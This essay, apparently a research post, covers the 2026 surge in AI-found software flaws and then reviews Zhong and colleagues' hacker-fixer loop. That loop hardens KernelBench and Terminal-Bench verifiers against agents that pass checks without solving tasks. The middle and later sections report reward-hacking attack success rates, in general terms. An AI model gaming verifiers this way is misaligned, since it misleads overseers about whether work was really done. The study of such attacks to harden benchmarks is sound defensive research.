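If the developers fix the first six of the ten flaws, a searcher with the same tool will need around ten million inputs to find the next one. For that searcher, the supply has nearly run out, even though four flaws remain. But a tool 1,000 times as likely to trigger each remaining flaw will find the next one in about ten thousand inputs. Fixing flaws removes the easy ones first, and the protection this gives depends on whether the next searcher has better tools.

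### The surge in flaws found by AI

In 2026, many searchers got better tools. According to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws by 27 July, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. In *The First CVE Wave* (CVEs are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), Garrity (2026) reported in May that year-to-date disclosures were up 157% for Mozilla and 563% for Chrome. Errata Security had given Chrome as an example of a project that intensive research could secure, but the increase suggests that years of research had left many flaws for better tools to find. Some of the rise may come from new code or from changes in what vendors report.

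Microsoft's monthly updates show a similar rise. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports 206 fixes in June and 622 in July. Schneier (2026) gives a lower figure for July, 570, followed by about 620 in August and 972 in September. Geer's removal formula gives a negative number of flaws for August and September because it assumes the search doesn't become more powerful from month to month. We therefore can't tell from these counts how many flaws remain.

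Finding a flaw doesn't reduce the supply until somebody fixes it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Claude models to search for flaws, had made 23,019 findings by May. The project's public ledger listed 1,611 of these, and 126 of those had become CVEs. Garrity (2026), in *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, counts 27 patches released for the 1,611 findings by 21 July. It isn't clear how the 27 patches fit with the 126 published CVEs, but on either count, most of the listed findings had no public fix yet.

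In April, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that it was unknown how plentiful vulnerabilities are. He expected AI to remove the obvious ones first and leave the subtle ones. By September, he was predicting that the number of vulnerabilities would keep rising as AI systems improved, then fall as the systems ran out of flaws to find. He didn't claim to know how high the number would go or when it would start to fall.

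Chauvin's best guess in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* is that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. Nobody had searched most of this code before, so many of the flaws were easy to find. He therefore doubts that any future model will find as many existing flaws as Mythos Preview did.

Chauvin also expects more thorough searching to favour defenders eventually, because attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. If the two sides search independently, however, attackers gain first. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds a fraction x of them. The attackers are left with 1,000 × x × (1 − x) usable flaws:

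| Share that each side finds | Flaws that only the attackers find |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 75% | about 188 |
| 99% | about 10 |

If both sides found 75%, the attackers would have about 19 times as many usable flaws as when both found 1%. Defenders do much better if they search first, or if both sides find mostly the same flaws. Chauvin thinks such overlap is likely when both use the same AI model. He still expects a difficult period in 2026 and 2027, because many users install patches slowly or not at all.

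### A flaw is not yet a route

Most flaws do not give an attacker a way through a safeguard. Geer (2019) assumes that about 1% of software bugs are vulnerabilities and notes that a good exploit may need more than one of them. Random fixes close routes that need several flaws much faster than routes that need only one. Suppose each route needs flaws in different components, and defenders fix half of all flaws at random. Half of the routes that need one flaw stay open, but only a quarter of those that need two and about 3% of those that need five. A fix at a chokepoint can close many routes at once.

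Attackers also use only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities that people find. CyberScoop reports that Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that were found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.8% and 2.2%. The Next Web gives 1.4% for all published vulnerabilities, so those found with AI seem about as likely as others to be exploited.

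The other 98.7% may still provide usable routes. Attackers have limited time, and many users install a patch before anyone attacks them. Chauvin notes that about 4,000 vulnerabilities were rated critical in 2025, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of exploited ones. Evidence of exploitation also often appears late, and the main AI tools were available for only part of the period. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quotes a finding by the research organisation RAND that a serious attacker can always get an affordable unknown vulnerability for almost any target. If that is right, routes can be available almost everywhere even though attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws.

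### The hacker-fixer loop

Agent benchmarks provide a more direct test, because researchers can close routes and then attack the same tasks again. Zhong and colleagues did this after their audit of 1,968 tasks, using a loop with three roles:

1. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without solving the task. It can learn from its failures within a round. If all three of its attempts fail, the loop stops and treats the task as robust against that hacker.
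2. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits the verifier to block it. If it decides that the hacker solved the task honestly, it leaves the verifier alone.
3. The solver tries to complete the task honestly with the edited verifier. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The loop added rounds for sharing patches and excluded any task that the solver couldn't pass in four attempts before the first round. In the main version, the hacker could read the verifier's source code, and fixers working on different tasks shared general patches.

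Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer. Zhong and colleagues then tested the patched verifiers against stronger models that couldn't read the source. They told these models to attack, giving them either a published idea or no hint. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Attempts that passed | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal-Bench before | Terminal-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
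| Attacks with a published idea | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without a hint | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

On KernelBench, the unhinted success rate of another strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, also fell from 61% to 0%. Each model made 49 unhinted attacks, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on attacks of this kind is below about 6%.

The hacker with access to the source was still finding new routes when the KernelBench run ended, so the zeros don't show that no routes were left. Zhong and colleagues also collected the test attacks only once and scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. They argue that this makes no difference, since their attackers couldn't see the verifier and got no feedback from it. That seems right for those attackers, but an agent that could see its attacks fail and try again might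 find a route that these submissions missed.

A search can stop finding routes even when some remain. In a weaker version of the loop, with no access to the source and no shared patches, the hacker stopped finding routes by the second round, but attacks with a published idea still succeeded 52% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% of its attacks without hints, the same rate as before any patches.

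### Shared and separate verifiers

The two benchmarks responded differently partly because they are built differently. The KernelBench tasks in the experiment share one verifier, so a patch from any task can protect all the others. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 100 tasks and tested the final verifier on one of them. That verifier contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from the task it was tested on.

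Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, and a shared patch can protect only the parts that tasks have in common, so a fix for one task often doesn't protect another. Zhong and colleagues also point out that changing the verifier can't fix some tasks, because honest and dishonest work on them produce the same observable result.

Separate tests are only part of the explanation, however. The eight published ideas for Terminal-Bench all target the machinery that runs the tests, and the tasks share much of that machinery, so a shared pool of patches should have helped. But the loop can only close routes that its hacker finds, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that some of these ideas, which people invented, required creative leaps that agents don't yet make.

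All eight ideas still worked after hardening, but less often, with success rates from 15% to 73%. Excluding passes that a judge considered honest, at least one of the eight still worked on 87% of the tasks, down from 100%. The original tasks had about three times as many attempts in this comparison, so the real decline may be smaller.

Some patches made matters worse. When the hacker couldn't read the source but tasks still shared patches, the success rate of attacks with a published idea rose from 43% to 51%, again counting only passes that the judge considered dishonest. Zhong and colleagues think the new protections gave these attacks more to exploit. Lenat made a similar claim about the rule changes after Eurisko's first win, but here a measurement supports it.

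### The cost to honest solutions

A verifier can also block attacks by rejecting almost everything. On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell by 11 percentage points. In one task, the fixer's new tests rejected solutions that used a different but reasonable method.

The problem was worse on KernelBench, where the researchers saved time by using a fixed reference solution as the solver. The reference didn't use the standard method that the instructions recommend, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that method. The final verifier stopped every test attack but also rejected every honest solution. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asked it to relax the verifier as little as possible. This raised the pass rate for honest solutions to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacks still failed. The 98%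 in the table depends on this repair.

The same repair had a very different effect on the fifth-round verifier. Before the repair, it accepted no honest solutions and no unhinted attacks from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Afterward, it accepted 98% of the honest solutions but also 61% of the attacks. It had seemed secure mostly because it rejected everything. By the eighth round, the repaired verifier could distinguish honest solutions from attacks, at least for the attacks in the test.

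We can combine attack and honest pass rates to estimate how hardening affects the share of successes that circumvent the verifier. Suppose an agent attacks a Terminal-Bench task one time in a hundred and otherwise works honestly, with the success rates in the table for unhinted attacks and honest solutions. Hardening then cuts the share of its successes that are circumventions from about 0.5% to about 0.26%, even though fewer honest solutions pass. This assumes that the agent attacks no more often after hardening. But if the stricter verifier rejects every honest solution to a task, the agent may become much more likely to cheat, as the results from *ImpossibleBench* suggest.

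### Closing the routes that an agent would find

Another reader commenting on Schneier's 2015 post argued that whether patching helps depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws, as well as on how many flaws there are. If both find exactly the same flaws, patching helps even when flaws are dense, but it may not help even when flaws are sparse if defenders look in different places and leave the flaws that attackers use.

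Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument for agents. A hacker from the same generation of models as the agent it guards against will probably find the same attacks, so the loop can be useful without closing every route. The Terminal-Bench results fit this argument. The success rate fell by 57% for attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro found itself, but by only 22% for attacks based on people's ideas. The two sets of attacks also differ in kind, so similarity between the models may not explain the whole gap. Without a hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro could still pass 30% of the hardened tasks at least once in three attempts.
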